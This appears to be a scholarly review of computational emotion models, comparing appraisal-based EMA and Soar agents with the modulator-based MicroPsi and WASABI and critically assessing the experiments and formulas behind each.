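Lazarus distinguished *problem-focused* coping, which changes the situation, for example by making a plan or asking for help, from *emotion-focused* coping, which changes how a person interprets the situation. EMA handles both by running appraisal in reverse. It finds the features of the causal interpretation that produced an emotion and tries to alter them, or to preserve them if the emotion is good.

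Gratch and Marsella illustrate this with a simulated cancer specialist, Dr. Tom, whose eleven-year-old patient, Jimmy, is dying in severe pain. Jimmy's mother, played by a human participant, asks the doctor to end the boy's suffering. The planner finds only one way to do this, giving large doses of morphine, which requires her approval. But Dr. Tom believes that morphine would hasten Jimmy's death, an outcome with a utility of −100. The program therefore forms an intention to get the mother's approval but also generates hope that she will refuse, which can lead the doctor to try to talk her out of agreeing.

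When she approves, the probability of each effect of the morphine rises to 90%. By the formula, the prospect of an earlier death now produces anger at the mother with an intensity of 90. The doctor could try to find another treatment, but if none is available he has several ways of changing his own mind:

- *Denial* lowers the probability that the morphine will hasten death. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the anger falls from 90 to 70, although nothing has changed for Jimmy.
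- *Positive reinterpretation* raises the utility of relieving his pain.
- *Mental disengagement* makes the doctor care less about the outcome.
- *Acceptance* leaves his preferences alone but drops the intention to prevent the death, so that his planning returns to it less often.

EMA's rules favour problem-focused strategies when the agent has a good deal of control, and waiting when it has little control but circumstances may change by themselves. They favour emotion-focused strategies when control and changeability are both low. To stop an agent from resolving its problems through wishful thinking alone, EMA changes beliefs and preferences in small steps and reverses a change if the agent observes something that contradicts it.

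By 2009, Marsella and Gratch had stopped sorting coping strategies into Lazarus's two kinds, problem-focused and emotion-focused, and instead grouped them by whether they alter attention, beliefs, desires or intentions. One reason was that making a plan can comfort someone who never carries it out, so the same act can change both the world and the person's view of it.

Each coping response changes the causal interpretation, and the appraisal rules immediately evaluate it again. A driver who feels guilty about an accident may persuade himself that the other driver caused it, and then become angry with her. Marsella and Gratch explain how emotions develop over time mainly through this cycle of appraisal, coping and reappraisal.

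The emotion-focused half of the cycle is unusual in an artificial agent. Decision theory normally treats an agent's preferences as fixed and expects its probabilities to follow the evidence, while EMA changes both because they are distressing. Gratch and Marsella argue that such distortions can be adaptive in people, since they reduce stress and strengthen relationships. This is a good reason to include them in a simulated person, but a much weaker one for a robot crossing a road, which has no stress to reduce and could be seriously damaged if it underestimated the risk of being hit by a car.

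### A pigeon in the laboratory

Marsella and Gratch's laboratory was filming two actors at 30 frames a second, for a study of gesture and posture, when a pigeon flew in through the window. The whole episode took 2.6 seconds. One actor, who was holding an umbrella, had raised her eyebrows by frame 5, about a sixth of a second into the clip, and looked afraid by frame 9. Between frames 13 and 23 she backed away and raised the umbrella as if to hit the bird. She began to relax around frame 29 and covered her mouth with her hand, apparently worried about the bird. From frame 62 she stopped retreating, then moved forward to help, smiling.

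EMA's version runs as follows:

| Step | New information in the causal interpretation | Appraisal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | There is an unexplained sound | Unexpected: surprise | Turn towards it |
| t3 | A bird is approaching | Unexpected: surprise | Work out what it may do |
| t4–t5 | The bird may attack and injure her | Undesirable, uncertain, low control: fear | Run away |
| t6 | The bird is now far enough away to hit | Undesirable, more control: anger | Plan to hit it |
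| t7 | Raising the umbrella would make a strike possible | Desirable, high control: hope | Raise the umbrella |
| t9 | The bird is tangled in the other actor's hair and hurt | Undesirable, controllable: anger | Help the bird |

The change from fear to anger shows how the cycle works. At t5 the bird is too close for the umbrella to be much use, so control is low and the agent runs. It runs only to escape, but after 300 milliseconds the extra distance brings the bird within the umbrella's range. The agent now has a possible defence against the same threat, and the appraisal changes because one of its inputs has changed.

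EMA fails at the last step, where it produces anger at the bird's injury, whereas the actor in the video seems to feel concern. Marsella and Gratch suggest adding rules for emotions felt on another's behalf. They also suggest that an agent might suppress such emotions while the other creature is dangerous, in which case the actor's concern would appear because the bird no longer threatened her.

Marsella and Gratch rightly offer the scenario as an illustration rather than a test. They wrote the list of propositions and actions after seeing the video, and they chose how many milliseconds each action would take. EMA also had no general way of inferring another creature's intentions, so they added a special rule that put the bird's possible attack into the causal interpretation. All the fear in the simulation follows from that rule. The example still shows that a single set of appraisal rules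 can produce a rapid sequence of different emotions if something else supplies the right information at the right time.

### Does appraisal have one level or several?

Some emotions arise in a fraction of a second, while others follow a long period of thought. Several psychologists explain this by proposing more than one level of appraisal. Klaus Scherer's theory has three, which work by innate responses, learned patterns and deliberate reasoning. In his theory, a person judges an event in a fixed order, checking first whether it is relevant, then what it implies, then whether she can cope with it, and finally whether it is acceptable by her own and other people's standards. Scherer argues that it would be wasteful to work out the causes and consequences of something before knowing whether it matters. Smith and Kirby propose a fast process that uses associations in memory and a slow one that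 reasons. The two run in parallel and combine their results.

Marsella and Gratch think that these theories confuse appraisal with inference. A woman who receives a hospital letter saying that she may have cancer is frightened at once. If the letter uses a technical term instead, she may become frightened only that evening, when she works out what the term means. On their account, appraisal is equally quick in both cases because it only matches a pattern in the causal interpretation. The delay comes from the reasoning that adds the bad news to that interpretation. They also hope that this quick, continuous check of everything in working memory can do the job of Simon's interrupt.

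All three theories can explain the pigeon video. Scherer's sequence fits it well, since surprise corresponds to relevance, fear to implications, the raised umbrella to coping, and concern for the bird to moral standards. In Smith and Kirby's theory, the surprise could come from the fast process and the concern from the slow one. Marsella and Gratch admit that a theory with several interacting processes, including EMA, is hard to refute because its defenders can always adjust what each process does and when.

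Both theories put relevance first, but they differ on whether the order of the later judgements can vary. EMA computes the other variables only for propositions already found relevant, but it can do so in whatever order the information arrives. Someone who finds water on the kitchen floor and knows how to shut it off could therefore judge her control over the leak before she knows what or who caused it. In Scherer's theory the order is fixed, and she would have to judge the cause first.

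Marsella and Gratch argue mainly that their design is simpler. This is persuasive for building agents, since an agent that plans needs a model of its situation anyway, and a few extra rules can derive appraisals from that model. It is less persuasive as psychology. Suppose a man who was once bitten by a dog tenses when he hears barking. Smith and Kirby can say that his memory supplies the appraisal directly, while Marsella and Gratch have to say that it first supplies a belief about danger, which he then appraises. It would take a clever experiment to tell these accounts apart. In a 2004 footnote citing Smith and Kirby, Marsella and Gratch allowed that human appraisals may come from multiple processes, some rapid and perceptual.

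### Testing EMA against people

For their first systematic test, Gratch and Marsella used the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, a clinical instrument that describes stressful situations in phases. In one situation, you urgently need a document that proves your professional qualifications and cannot find it. A few days later it is still missing, and in the end you have to prove your qualifications in a less satisfactory way. People report how they would feel and cope as the situation develops, and clinicians compare their answers with the typical pattern for healthy adults.

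Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, translated such situations into EMA's language and compared the program's appraisals, emotions and coping strategies with that pattern. They concluded that it "did quite well" but needed development in places. A journal version, *Evaluating a computational model of emotion*, followed in 2005. The results led them to revise the rules for emotions. Anger originally required only an undesirable event that was someone's fault, and they added the requirement about control afterwards. The test could therefore expose some errors in the model, but the same data cannot also confirm the new rule.

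Other people had written the situations, which helped, but Gratch and Marsella still had to decide which propositions, actions and utilities each one contained, and a different encoding might have given different emotions. *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* points out that appraisal theories lack the detail needed to judge whether a program implements them correctly. When EMA's results differ from people's answers, the fault could lie in the theory, the program or the encoding. The questionnaire also asks people to imagine how they would react, which they may not do well.

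A later experiment used real events to test a narrower question on which models of emotion disagree: how the probability of an outcome and its utility combine to set the strength of an emotion. EMA multiplies them, some models add them, and others use the change in probability since some earlier moment. Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, recruited 107 people to play the board game Battleship, with $10 apparently at stake. Each player's opponent secretly worked for the researchers, could see the player's board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses, so the researchers decided who would win. Players rated their emotions, their chance of winning and how much they wanted to win. They gave these ratings three times: at the start, when one side had lost three of its four ships, and at the end.

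Using data from 101 players, the researchers fitted an equation of each type. The equation that multiplied probability by utility fitted best for all four emotions, with r² values (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.93 for hope, 0.92 for fear, 0.83 for sadness and 0.80 for joy. Adding the two fitted nearly as well for joy (0.77) but badly for fear (0.30). Equations that used the change in probability did worse than guessing the average, although earlier experiments had found that such changes predict elation and disappointment after a single gamble. The researchers suggest that these equations fail in a game with many moves because it is unclear which earlier moment the change should be measured from.

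The results for joy and sadness fit EMA less well. Its rules produce these emotions only when an outcome is certain, but in the fitted equations they grew gradually, with sadness rising roughly as the cube of the probability of losing. The researchers point out that players may have felt a little joy whenever they sank a ship, which would make a sharp threshold look gradual. They still judged EMA and one other program, FearNot!, to be the only models in their survey consistent with the data.

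I would not read too much into the high r² values. The researchers divided the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win and fitted the equations to each group's average at up to five stages of the game. The equations had four adjustable numbers and were fitted to at most 20 points for each emotion. Averages also vary much less than individual players do. More importantly, the experiment tested one formula, not the mechanism behind it. Any agent that could estimate its chance of winning and the value of winning would have both of the formula's inputs, even without causal links, beliefs about intentions or coping strategies.

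Observers' impressions are even weaker evidence. Gratch and Marsella used EMA in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a training simulation in which an officer deals with a traffic accident that has badly injured a boy. Fifteen cadets had tried it by 2004, and most rated the characters' behaviour quite natural. But in early trials, slow speech software sometimes made a character pause before answering, and trainees took the pauses for emotional turmoil and wondered what the character was hiding.

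### What an agent would need

If Marsella and Gratch are right, an agent that can be afraid must represent possible future events separately. In their example, a doctor considers giving Jimmy morphine, which is likely to relieve his pain and likely to hasten his death. If those outcomes have utilities of 100 and −100 and each has a 90% chance, the expected utility is 90 − 90 = 0, the same as for an action with no effects. EMA appraises the two outcomes separately, so its doctor can switch between hope and distress depending on which one he is thinking about, which an agent that evaluates the future only as a single number could not do.

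Anger and guilt require some representation of responsibility, which includes who acted and, in the fuller versions of the theory, whether they meant to and could have done otherwise. An agent trained alone in a maze would have little reason to learn this. Control is more widely useful but easy to confuse with likelihood. A walker may be unable to avoid a car that she thinks will probably miss her, yet able to step out of the way of one coming straight at her. To tell these situations apart, an agent needs to represent what its own actions could change.

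The rest of the agent must also use this information. When the trainee in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise arrives and asks what happened, the simulated sergeant picks the event with the strongest appraisal and answers that there was an accident. A program that picked the most recent event would answer that the trainee had arrived. The same appraisals influence which plan the sergeant chooses and, if he is shifting the blame, whether he says that the other driver "rammed into us". If a researcher could detect information about control inside a trained network, but that information had no effect on the agent's plans or responses, it would not function as an appraisal on Marsella and Gratch's account.

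Marsella and Gratch argue that the shared model is made of symbols, like the propositions and actions in EMA. Their list of requirements does not depend on this. Moors and her colleagues allow appraisals to use representations spread across a network, so a trained agent might meet the requirements without containing a symbol like STRIKE. Generality could be harder to achieve. Clark Elliott's earlier program, the Affective Reasoner, needed specific rules for each subject, such as a football rule that made a goal desirable if the agent supported the scoring team. EMA applies the same appraisal rules to a pigeon, a lost certificate and a dying child. A network with one internal state for falling rocks and an unrelated one for hostile players might respond well to both, but it would be closer to Elliott's subject-specific rules than to EMA's general ones.

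## Marinier, Laird and Lewis's view: controlling behaviour already requires appraisal

In EMA, only the coping strategies need the individual appraisals, so someone building an agent that plans and acts but never copes could remove the appraisals and keep most of the rest of the program. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) argue in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* that an agent can't control its own behaviour without appraisals, because it needs the same information to decide what to attend to, what to expect and what to do. On their view, an agent produces appraisals in the course of its ordinary work, and emotions are a by-product.

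### How Soar chooses an action

Marinier, Laird and Lewis built their model in Soar. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar's decision cycle. Each cycle begins by adding new perceptions and retrieved memories to working memory. All rules that match its contents then fire in parallel. Some rules draw conclusions, such as that an object is close enough to pick up. Others propose *operators*, which are possible internal or external actions, or rate proposed operators. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure selects one operator. Further rules carry it out, and the cycle ends by sending any commands to the motors.

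A proposal lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. If a rule proposes that a robot move forward while its path is clear, the proposal disappears when an obstacle comes within range. Long deliberation can also end suddenly. If an agent has opened a subordinate workspace to decide which of several blocks to move, and a person takes away all but one, Soar selects the remaining block and closes the workspace. Soar can therefore interrupt what it is doing without a dedicated alarm, provided the new event affects a rule that somebody wrote or the agent learned.

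### Two lights and two buttons

Soar's cycle doesn't determine what an agent should work out about its surroundings. For that, Marinier, Laird and Lewis turned to PEACTIDM, a set of eight functions that Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, had listed as those an agent performs when it responds to events: Perceive, Encode, Attend, Comprehend, Tasking, Intend, Decode and Motor.

To illustrate them, the researchers adapted one of Newell's examples. A woman watches two lights, each with its own button. When a light comes on, she has to turn it off by pressing its button.

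| Function | In this task | Appraisals produced | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Sets the goal and predicts that a light will come on | Outcome probability | Comprehend |
| Perceive | Registers the light | Suddenness, unpredictability | Attend |
| Encode | Works out which light it is and whether it matters for the task | Goal relevance, intrinsic pleasantness | Attend |
| Attend | Selects the light over anything else in view | None | |
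| Comprehend | Checks the light against the prediction | Conduciveness, discrepancy from expectation, cause, control, power | Intend |
| Intend | Chooses a button and predicts that the light will go off | Outcome probability | Comprehend, on the next cycle |
| Decode, Motor | Work out the finger movement and make it | None | |

*Conduciveness* is how much an event helps or hinders the goal. *Discrepancy from expectation* is how much the event differs from what the agent predicted, and *outcome probability* is how confident the agent was in that prediction.

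An agent can attend to only one thing at a time, so it needs a measure of how sudden or relevant each thing is. It also has to make predictions before it can recognise that one was wrong. In the Soar version, the agent generates a separate proposal to attend to each thing in view, and the early appraisals influence which proposal is selected. The appraisals of the selected thing become the *active frame*, and Comprehend adds more to it. Unlike EMA, this agent doesn't finish appraising the things it doesn't attend to, which saves work.

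This arrangement also bears on the dispute over the order of appraisals. Scherer proposed a fixed order for efficiency. Marinier, Laird and Lewis add that some appraisals can't come earlier, however much effort the agent spends. Discrepancy, for example, has to wait until the agent has attended to an event and compared it with a prediction. Their order is partial, so it is looser than Scherer's but stricter than EMA's.

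Suppose that after several normal trials the experimenter secretly disconnects the buttons. The woman presses the correct button, confident that the light will go off, but it stays on. High confidence combined with high discrepancy produces surprise. She may press again, with less confidence, and after a few attempts she realises that the button doesn't work. Her emotion then depends on whom she holds responsible. She may be ashamed if she thinks she broke the button, or angry if she thinks the researcher is thwarting her, especially if money was at stake.

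The program covers only the beginning of this story. In the button task, it computes suddenness, goal relevance, conduciveness, outcome probability and discrepancy, but not cause, so it cannot produce shame or anger. The researchers' labelling function classifies its state as displeasure. The agent then marks the task as complete, although the light is still on.

### Eleven of Scherer's sixteen dimensions

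Most appraisal theories have six to eight dimensions. Marinier and his co-authors had no strong commitment to Scherer's theory, but it has sixteen, so they were less likely to miss an important one. The dimensions fall into the four stages of Scherer's sequence:

- *Relevance* covers suddenness, unfamiliarity, unpredictability, intrinsic pleasantness and goal relevance.
- *Implication* covers who or what caused the event, the motive behind it, outcome probability, discrepancy from expectation, conduciveness and urgency.
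- *Coping potential* covers control, power and how well the agent could adjust to the outcome.
- *Normative significance* covers how the event fits the agent's own standards and other people's.

The program leaves out unfamiliarity, urgency, adjustment and both kinds of standard. Without standards, it cannot represent what is distinctive about guilt. Leaving out urgency matters more for a comparison with alarms, because alarms are for events that cannot wait.

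In Scherer's theory, an emotion's name labels a region in a space of possible appraisals. Fear and rage lie in different regions partly because fear involves very little power and rage involves a good deal. The program has no variable for fear or rage. Its emotion is the active frame, and the researchers attached labels only to analyse the results.

### Emotion, mood and feeling

To decide how much an emotion should influence behaviour, the agent reduces the frame to a single intensity:

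I = [(1 − OP) × (1 − DE) + OP × DE] × (average of the other numerical appraisals)

OP is outcome probability and DE is discrepancy, each between 0 and 1. The average uses absolute values. The expression in square brackets measures surprise. It equals 1 if the woman was certain the light would go off but it stays on, and 0 if she was certain and it goes off. If she thought the chances were even, the expression equals 0.5 either way.

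When the first light comes on, the agent hasn't yet checked its prediction, so it leaves discrepancy out and multiplies OP by the average. With every appraisal set to 1 for simplicity, the result is joy with an intensity of 1. Comprehend then confirms that the light was expected, and the intensity drops to 0. When the disconnected button fails, conduciveness is −1 and the discrepancy is 1, so the intensity stays at 1 and the unpleasant emotion persists. (The published formula also halves the appraisals that can be negative before averaging them. The worked example leaves this out, and including it would make the first intensity 0.83.)

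Marinier, Laird and Lewis wanted expected events to produce weaker emotions than unexpected ones, but under their formula a fully expected event produces no emotion at all. A man who had been certain for months that his wife was dying would feel nothing when she died. Gratch and Marsella's Battleship players, by contrast, grew sadder as defeat became more certain. EMA can represent this because it multiplies desirability by likelihood, but it has no similar way to make an unexpected loss hurt more than an expected one.

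Emotions also affect later emotions. Marinier and Laird's earlier program, Soar-Emote, described in *Toward a Comprehensive Computational Model of Emotions and Feelings*, combined appraisal and coping from Gratch and Marsella with Damasio's distinction between an emotion and the feeling of it. For Damasio, an emotion changes the body, and a feeling is the perception of that change. The later model keeps the distinction but has almost no simulated body. Its *mood* is a running summary of past emotions, and its *feeling* combines mood with the current emotion. Both, like an emotion, are sets of values on the appraisal dimensions.

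On each cycle, the mood moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion and also decays by 1%. If later events are neutral, it loses half its strength in about six cycles, which is less than a third of a second at Soar's usual 50 milliseconds per cycle. A human mood can last all day. Marinier, Laird and Lewis call these percentages experimental, and they would be easy to change, but with the current values the mood is closer to a short-term average of recent emotions than to a human mood.

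The agent combines mood and emotion separately on each dimension. If m is the mood's value and x the emotion's, the feeling is:

C(m, x) = 0.1 × sign(S) × log_b(|S| + 1)

where S = sign(m) × (b^(10|m|) − 1) + sign(x) × (b^(10|x|) − 1)

The base b is about 2.718 when m and x have the same sign and 1.1 when they have opposite signs, and results are limited to the range −1 to 1. When two values have the same sign, the result is close to their sum if they are small and close to the one larger in magnitude if they are large. For example, a setback with a conduciveness of −0.8 produces a feeling of −0.8 in a neutral mood. A good mood of 0.6 softens the feeling to −0.33, while a bad mood of −0.6 makes it only slightly worse, at −0.81.

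Combining an emotion and a mood one dimension at a time can also produce a feeling unlike either. Marinier, Laird and Lewis predict that a joyful emotion in an anxious mood can be felt as displeasure, but they had not tested this on people.

### Giving up in a maze

The second task, *Eaters*, gave the agent more to do. It is a simple game like Pac-Man in which the agent sees only the four squares next to it and has to reach a given location. Each direction is something the agent can attend to.

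Suppose the goal lies to the east and the agent has just arrived from the west, but a wall blocks its way. The wall is unpleasant and unexpected, and it lies in the direction of the goal, so the agent will probably attend to it first. During Comprehend, the agent appraises the wall as low in conduciveness, control and power. Discrepancy is high because the agent nearly always predicts a clear path. The agent can't walk through the wall, so it ignores the wall and considers the other directions. These all lead away from the goal, and the agent ignores them too.

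With no options left, the agent turns to Tasking and sets itself an easier subtask: reaching the next column to the east at any height. Moving north now counts as moving sideways rather than away from the target, so the agent can go around the wall. During a subtask, it can also abandon the goal if the conduciveness of its current feeling is negative. It makes a weighted random choice between giving up and attending to the remaining directions, and the weight on giving up rises exponentially with the intensity of the bad feeling. A good mood makes the agent more likely to persist after a single setback.

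The researchers ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. In the first four, the goal was 44 moves away. The first maze was open, the second had walls along the route, the third required one subtask and the fourth required four. In the fifth, the goal was impossible to reach. Harder mazes generally took longer, but the agent gave up on the impossible maze slightly sooner than it did on the fourth, because it detected that its subtasks weren't bringing it closer. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in every maze except the impossible one. When the agent gave up on the third or fourth maze, it had nearly equal numbers of positive and negative feelings.

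Marinier and his co-authors compared their system with a list by Rosalind Picard of five properties that an emotional system should have:

| Property | Basis for the researchers' assessment |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that appears to arise from emotion | The maze results |
| Fast "primary" emotions | The design, since some appraisals arise during perception |
| Emotions that come from reasoning | The design, since appraisals depend on goals and predictions |
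| Emotional experience | Partial: the feeling is available in working memory, but the agent has only a trivial body |
| Interaction between emotion and other processes | Partial: feelings affect the decision to give up |

The maze experiments therefore tested only the first property directly, and only weakly. The researchers argue that feelings influence behaviour, citing the different patterns of feeling in successful and unsuccessful runs. But they had programmed bad feelings to make giving up more likely, so some influence was guaranteed. A stronger test would have replaced the feeling with a count of steps without progress and checked whether the agent did any worse. Marinier and his co-authors acknowledge that the agent could have given up sensibly without emotions, moods or feelings, though they describe these as "a natural way to achieve this".

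### Is emotion really not an addition?

Marinier and his co-authors contrast their Soar agent with Eva Hudlicka's architecture MAMID, in which one module turns a description of the situation into an emotional state. An engineer could replace the appraisals in that module with any other method that produced the same emotions, and the other modules would work as before. This wouldn't work with the Soar agent, because it uses suddenness and goal relevance to decide what to attend to before there is any emotion. Asking whether an appraisal could be replaced in this way is a good way to tell whether it is part of how an agent controls its behaviour, however the agent was built.

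The argument is persuasive for relevance, prediction and discrepancy, since it is hard to see how an agent with limited attention in an uncertain world could manage without something like them. The case for responsibility is much weaker. In Eaters, the causal agent is always "nature" and the motive is always "chance", so neither value can inform a decision. An agent that lives among others may need to judge who did what and why, and it cannot have anger, shame or guilt without doing so, but neither program demonstrates this need.

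Even if control requires appraisals, it may not require emotions. The researchers' diagram of Soar includes an *appraisal detector*, which turns the active frame into the current emotion and passes its effects to the rest of the system. They added this detector and the machinery for mood and feeling to Soar as dedicated mechanisms. A person also wrote the rules behind the appraisals, including the ones that make walls unpleasant and clear paths expected, so the agent learned none of these values.

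The researchers' best reply is that appraisals give an agent common terms for describing different tasks. A rule that favours sudden events works equally well for lights and walls, and a rule for giving up on a hopeless goal doesn't need to mention mazes. This advantage is a reason to add appraisals to a design, but it does not show that every agent already has them. Standard Soar compares operators through preferences, such as "A is better than B", which can reflect how relevant something is without representing relevance as a separate quantity.

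Jin (2025), in *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, makes the bolder claim that Soar needs no module to create emotions, only one that recognises patterns in what it already does. Jin equates detecting an impasse with surprise, searching for a solution in a subordinate workspace with nervousness, and storing the solution as a new rule with relief. Jin extends the idea to any mind that pursues targets, describing sadness as settling for a lower target and grief as deleting a goal.

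This removes the appraisal detector, but it means finding emotions almost everywhere. Laird explains that impasses are routine in Soar. A robot told to fetch something reaches one whenever it has no single rule for fetching and must break the job into steps. It may also reach one while waiting for a movement to finish. On Jin's mapping, the robot would be surprised each time. Relief would be less reliable, because Soar doesn't store a new rule when it resolves an impasse using numerical estimates of reward. A recogniser could perhaps distinguish routine impasses from worrying ones, but it would need information about how much was at stake, which an appraisal would have to provide.

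### Feeling as a reward

If appraisals are useful for control, they might also help an agent learn. Soar has had reinforcement learning since the mid-2000s. Some of its rules assign estimated values to operators, and Soar updates these values after each action. The reward comes from other rules, such as one that fires when a robot has picked up the right object.

In *Emotion-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Marinier and Laird replaced this kind of reward with the agent's feeling, which *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) describes as a synthesis of many appraisals. Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, develops the idea and treats emotion as an *intrinsic* motivator, meaning that the reward comes from the agent's own evaluation of events. The thesis also extends the system to set its own learning rate and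 exploration rate. The exploration rate determines how often the agent tries an action other than the one it currently rates highest.

A feeling can serve as a reward because it reduces to one number. The intensity formula gives its size, and conduciveness gives its sign. An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal 44 moves away has nothing to learn from until it happens to reach it, whereas feelings can change at every step and so provide rewards earlier. Mood may also help by letting a good or bad event affect the rewards for the next few actions.

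Any gain in learning speed might come only from the designer's distance estimate, not from emotion. In Eaters, conduciveness depends on whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, which is judged by that estimate. If feelings carry this information into the reward, the agent gets feedback on its progress at each step. To credit emotion with the improvement, researchers would need to compare the agent with one that received the distance estimate directly as a reward, and with another that had emotions but no mood.

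Rewarding progress also has a well-known drawback. An agent rewarded for being near its goal may get stuck at a wall between them, because going around it first means moving away from the goal. Laird notes that a reward based on distance to an object "could have some issues". The subtasks in Eaters avoid this problem by temporarily changing what counts as progress, but the designer supplied those subtasks too.

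The agent in this design learns which actions lead to good feelings, but it does not learn how to appraise. This is the most important point for a comparison with trained agents. As of 2009, Marinier, Laird and Lewis had not yet explored how an agent might learn appraisal values.

### Appraisal in Soar since 2008

In *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, a report to the US Air Force, Laird (2007) called the exact role of emotion in cognitive architecture "murky" and said it needed further research. The appraisal detector never became a standard part of Soar. It does not appear in the diagram in Laird's 2022 introduction, where he writes that Soar has no built-in intrinsic reward and that only an experimental version used appraisals to provide it.

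Soar's *Publications* page lists five papers on emotion or appraisal by Marinier and Laird, alone or with Lewis, between 2004 and 2008. Researchers later used Soar to control robots, play games and learn tasks from human instruction. These agents decided what mattered and what to do next without an appraisal detector, which is strong evidence against the idea that controlling behaviour requires a separate mechanism for emotion. Control could still require the information that appraisal provides, since the agents may well have used information about relevance and expectation in other forms.

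The next paper on the list with "emotion" in its title dates from 2024. In it, Paul Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues propose adding emotion to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what Soar, ACT-R and similar architectures share. Laird, a central collaborator on Marinier's thesis, evidently still thought sixteen years later that the shared design was incomplete.

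## Emotion as a setting of global parameters

In Marinier, Laird and Lewis's agent, an emotion is a set of judgements about whatever the agent is attending to. Other researchers place emotion in how an agent processes everything. When a car speeds towards the walker, she moves faster, takes in less detail and cannot keep her mind on dinner. These changes are more like the settings of a machine than judgements about the car or instructions to jump aside, and on this view her fear is one combination of settings.

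Each setting is a *modulator*, a parameter that changes how an agent processes information, such as how quickly or selectively, without specifying an action. Together, the modulators form a *global control state*, an internal state that simultaneously changes the way many parts of the agent work.

### Needs and modulators in PSI and MicroPsi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed PSI theory at the University of Bamberg to explain complicated behaviour with very few ingredients. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje build every kind of memory from a single element, a simplified neuron. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) describes how people use perception, memory, planning and action to satisfy five basic needs, and how emotion interacts with this process.

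Joscha Bach based the cognitive architecture MicroPsi on Dörner's theory. In *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators* (2012), he grants that appraisal models describe the behaviour of emotional agents well, but argues that they explain little about how emotion works within an agent's thinking. MicroPsi has needs and modulators, from which emotions are supposed to emerge, but no component for fear or joy.

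A need in MicroPsi is like a tank that slowly runs dry. Some needs are bodily, such as food and rest. Others are social, such as belonging to a group, or cognitive, such as competence and the reduction of uncertainty. A need makes itself felt as an *urge*, and a separate quantity measures how soon the agent must act:

urge strength = weight × (1 − current level)²

urgency = weight × ((k − time remaining) / k)²

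The level runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and k is how far ahead of a deadline the urgency starts to rise. With a weight of 1, a need at level 0.5 produces an urge of 0.25, and a need at 0.1 produces an urge of 0.81. Urgency can be high even when the urge is weak, as when someone is slightly hungry and the only shop is about to close.

Filling a need produces a pleasure signal, draining it produces a pain signal, and the agent learns from both. Its reward therefore comes from several needs with different weights, rather than from one score as in most reinforcement learning.

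The needs also set the modulators. The architecture diagram in Bach (2015) shows four of them: arousal, resolution, selection threshold and securing rate. A later version of MicroPsi adds valence and dominance.

| Modulator | What sets it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Pleasure minus pain, over all needs | The overall evaluation of the situation as good or bad |
| Arousal | The combined strength and urgency of all needs | Energy, readiness to act, speed of reaction |
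| Dominance | Competence, both in general and at the current task | Whether the agent approaches or withdraws |
| Resolution level | Rises with the strength of the current goal, falls with its urgency | How much detail the agent considers |
| Selection threshold | Rises with the strength and urgency of the current goal, falls when general competence is low | How hard it is for another motive to take over |
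| Securing rate | Falls with the strength and urgency of the leading motive, rises with uncertainty and low competence | How often the agent checks its surroundings |

Dominance shows how simple the rules are. If C is the current level of the agent's need for competence and S is its skill at the task in hand, then:

dominance = √(C × S) + S − 1

A walker with general competence C = 0.64 who is good at dodging cars (S = 0.81) has a dominance of 0.72 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.53. If she is bad at it (S = 0.25), her dominance is 0.4 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.35, and she will tend to retreat. General competence matters because it gives the agent a rule of thumb for how much risk to take, as Bach explains in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*.

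A modulator moves gradually, at its own speed, toward the value set by the agent's needs and later drifts back to a baseline, so the walker stays tense for a while after the car has gone. Differences in baseline and speed give agents something like personalities.

### From settings to named emotions

As the car approaches, the walker's need to avoid injury becomes strong and very urgent. Her arousal rises, the selection threshold rises enough that she stops thinking about dinner, and the urgency lowers her resolution level. The securing rate depends on how well she thinks she can cope. If she is confident, she fixes on a gap between two parked cars and stops looking around; otherwise she keeps glancing about. An exam three months away would raise her resolution level and make her think in more detail, because the need is strong but not urgent.

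In MicroPsi, an emotion's name is a label that an observer, or the agent itself, can give to a range of parameter settings. Joy is positive valence with high arousal, and bliss is positive valence with a high resolution level. Many other models use only pleasure, arousal and dominance. Lin, Spraragen and Zyda (2012), in *Computational Models of Emotion and Cognition*, point out that anger and anxiety both combine low pleasure with high arousal but differ in dominance, because an anxious person feels less in control.

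The program WASABI, by Christian Becker-Asano and Ipke Wachsmuth, uses simple rules to change these dimensions over time. Each event pushes a short-lived emotional value up or down. This value gradually raises the agent's mood while it is positive and lowers it while it is negative. Both the value and the mood return to neutral as if pulled by springs, the mood more slowly. WASABI converts the result into a point in the space of pleasure, arousal and dominance. According to Lin and colleagues, the mood limits which actions and goals the agent considers next and makes the agent more optimistic or pessimistic about its plans.

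They also object that this conversion loses information. Anger at a driver and anger at a parking ticket might map to the same point, and an agent that knew only the point could not tell what it was angry at. MicroPsi handles this by attaching the state to an object through an appraisal of what matters to the agent's needs. This is sensible, but it means that modulators supplement appraisal rather than replace it.

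Many things besides emotions change how a whole mind works. Dancy (2019), in *A hybrid cognitive architecture with primal affect and physiology*, asks how a model could combine being tired, caffeinated and afraid. Coffee raises arousal, and lack of sleep affects memory. A global change of settings may therefore be part of every emotion without being enough to make a state an emotion.

Designers disagree on which way the settings should move. In MicroPsi, a strong and urgent motive makes the agent check its surroundings less, while in a design by Meyer that Lin and colleagues describe, fear makes the agent check more. People seem to do both at different times. MicroPsi can produce either behavior, depending on competence, but this flexibility also makes it harder to refute.

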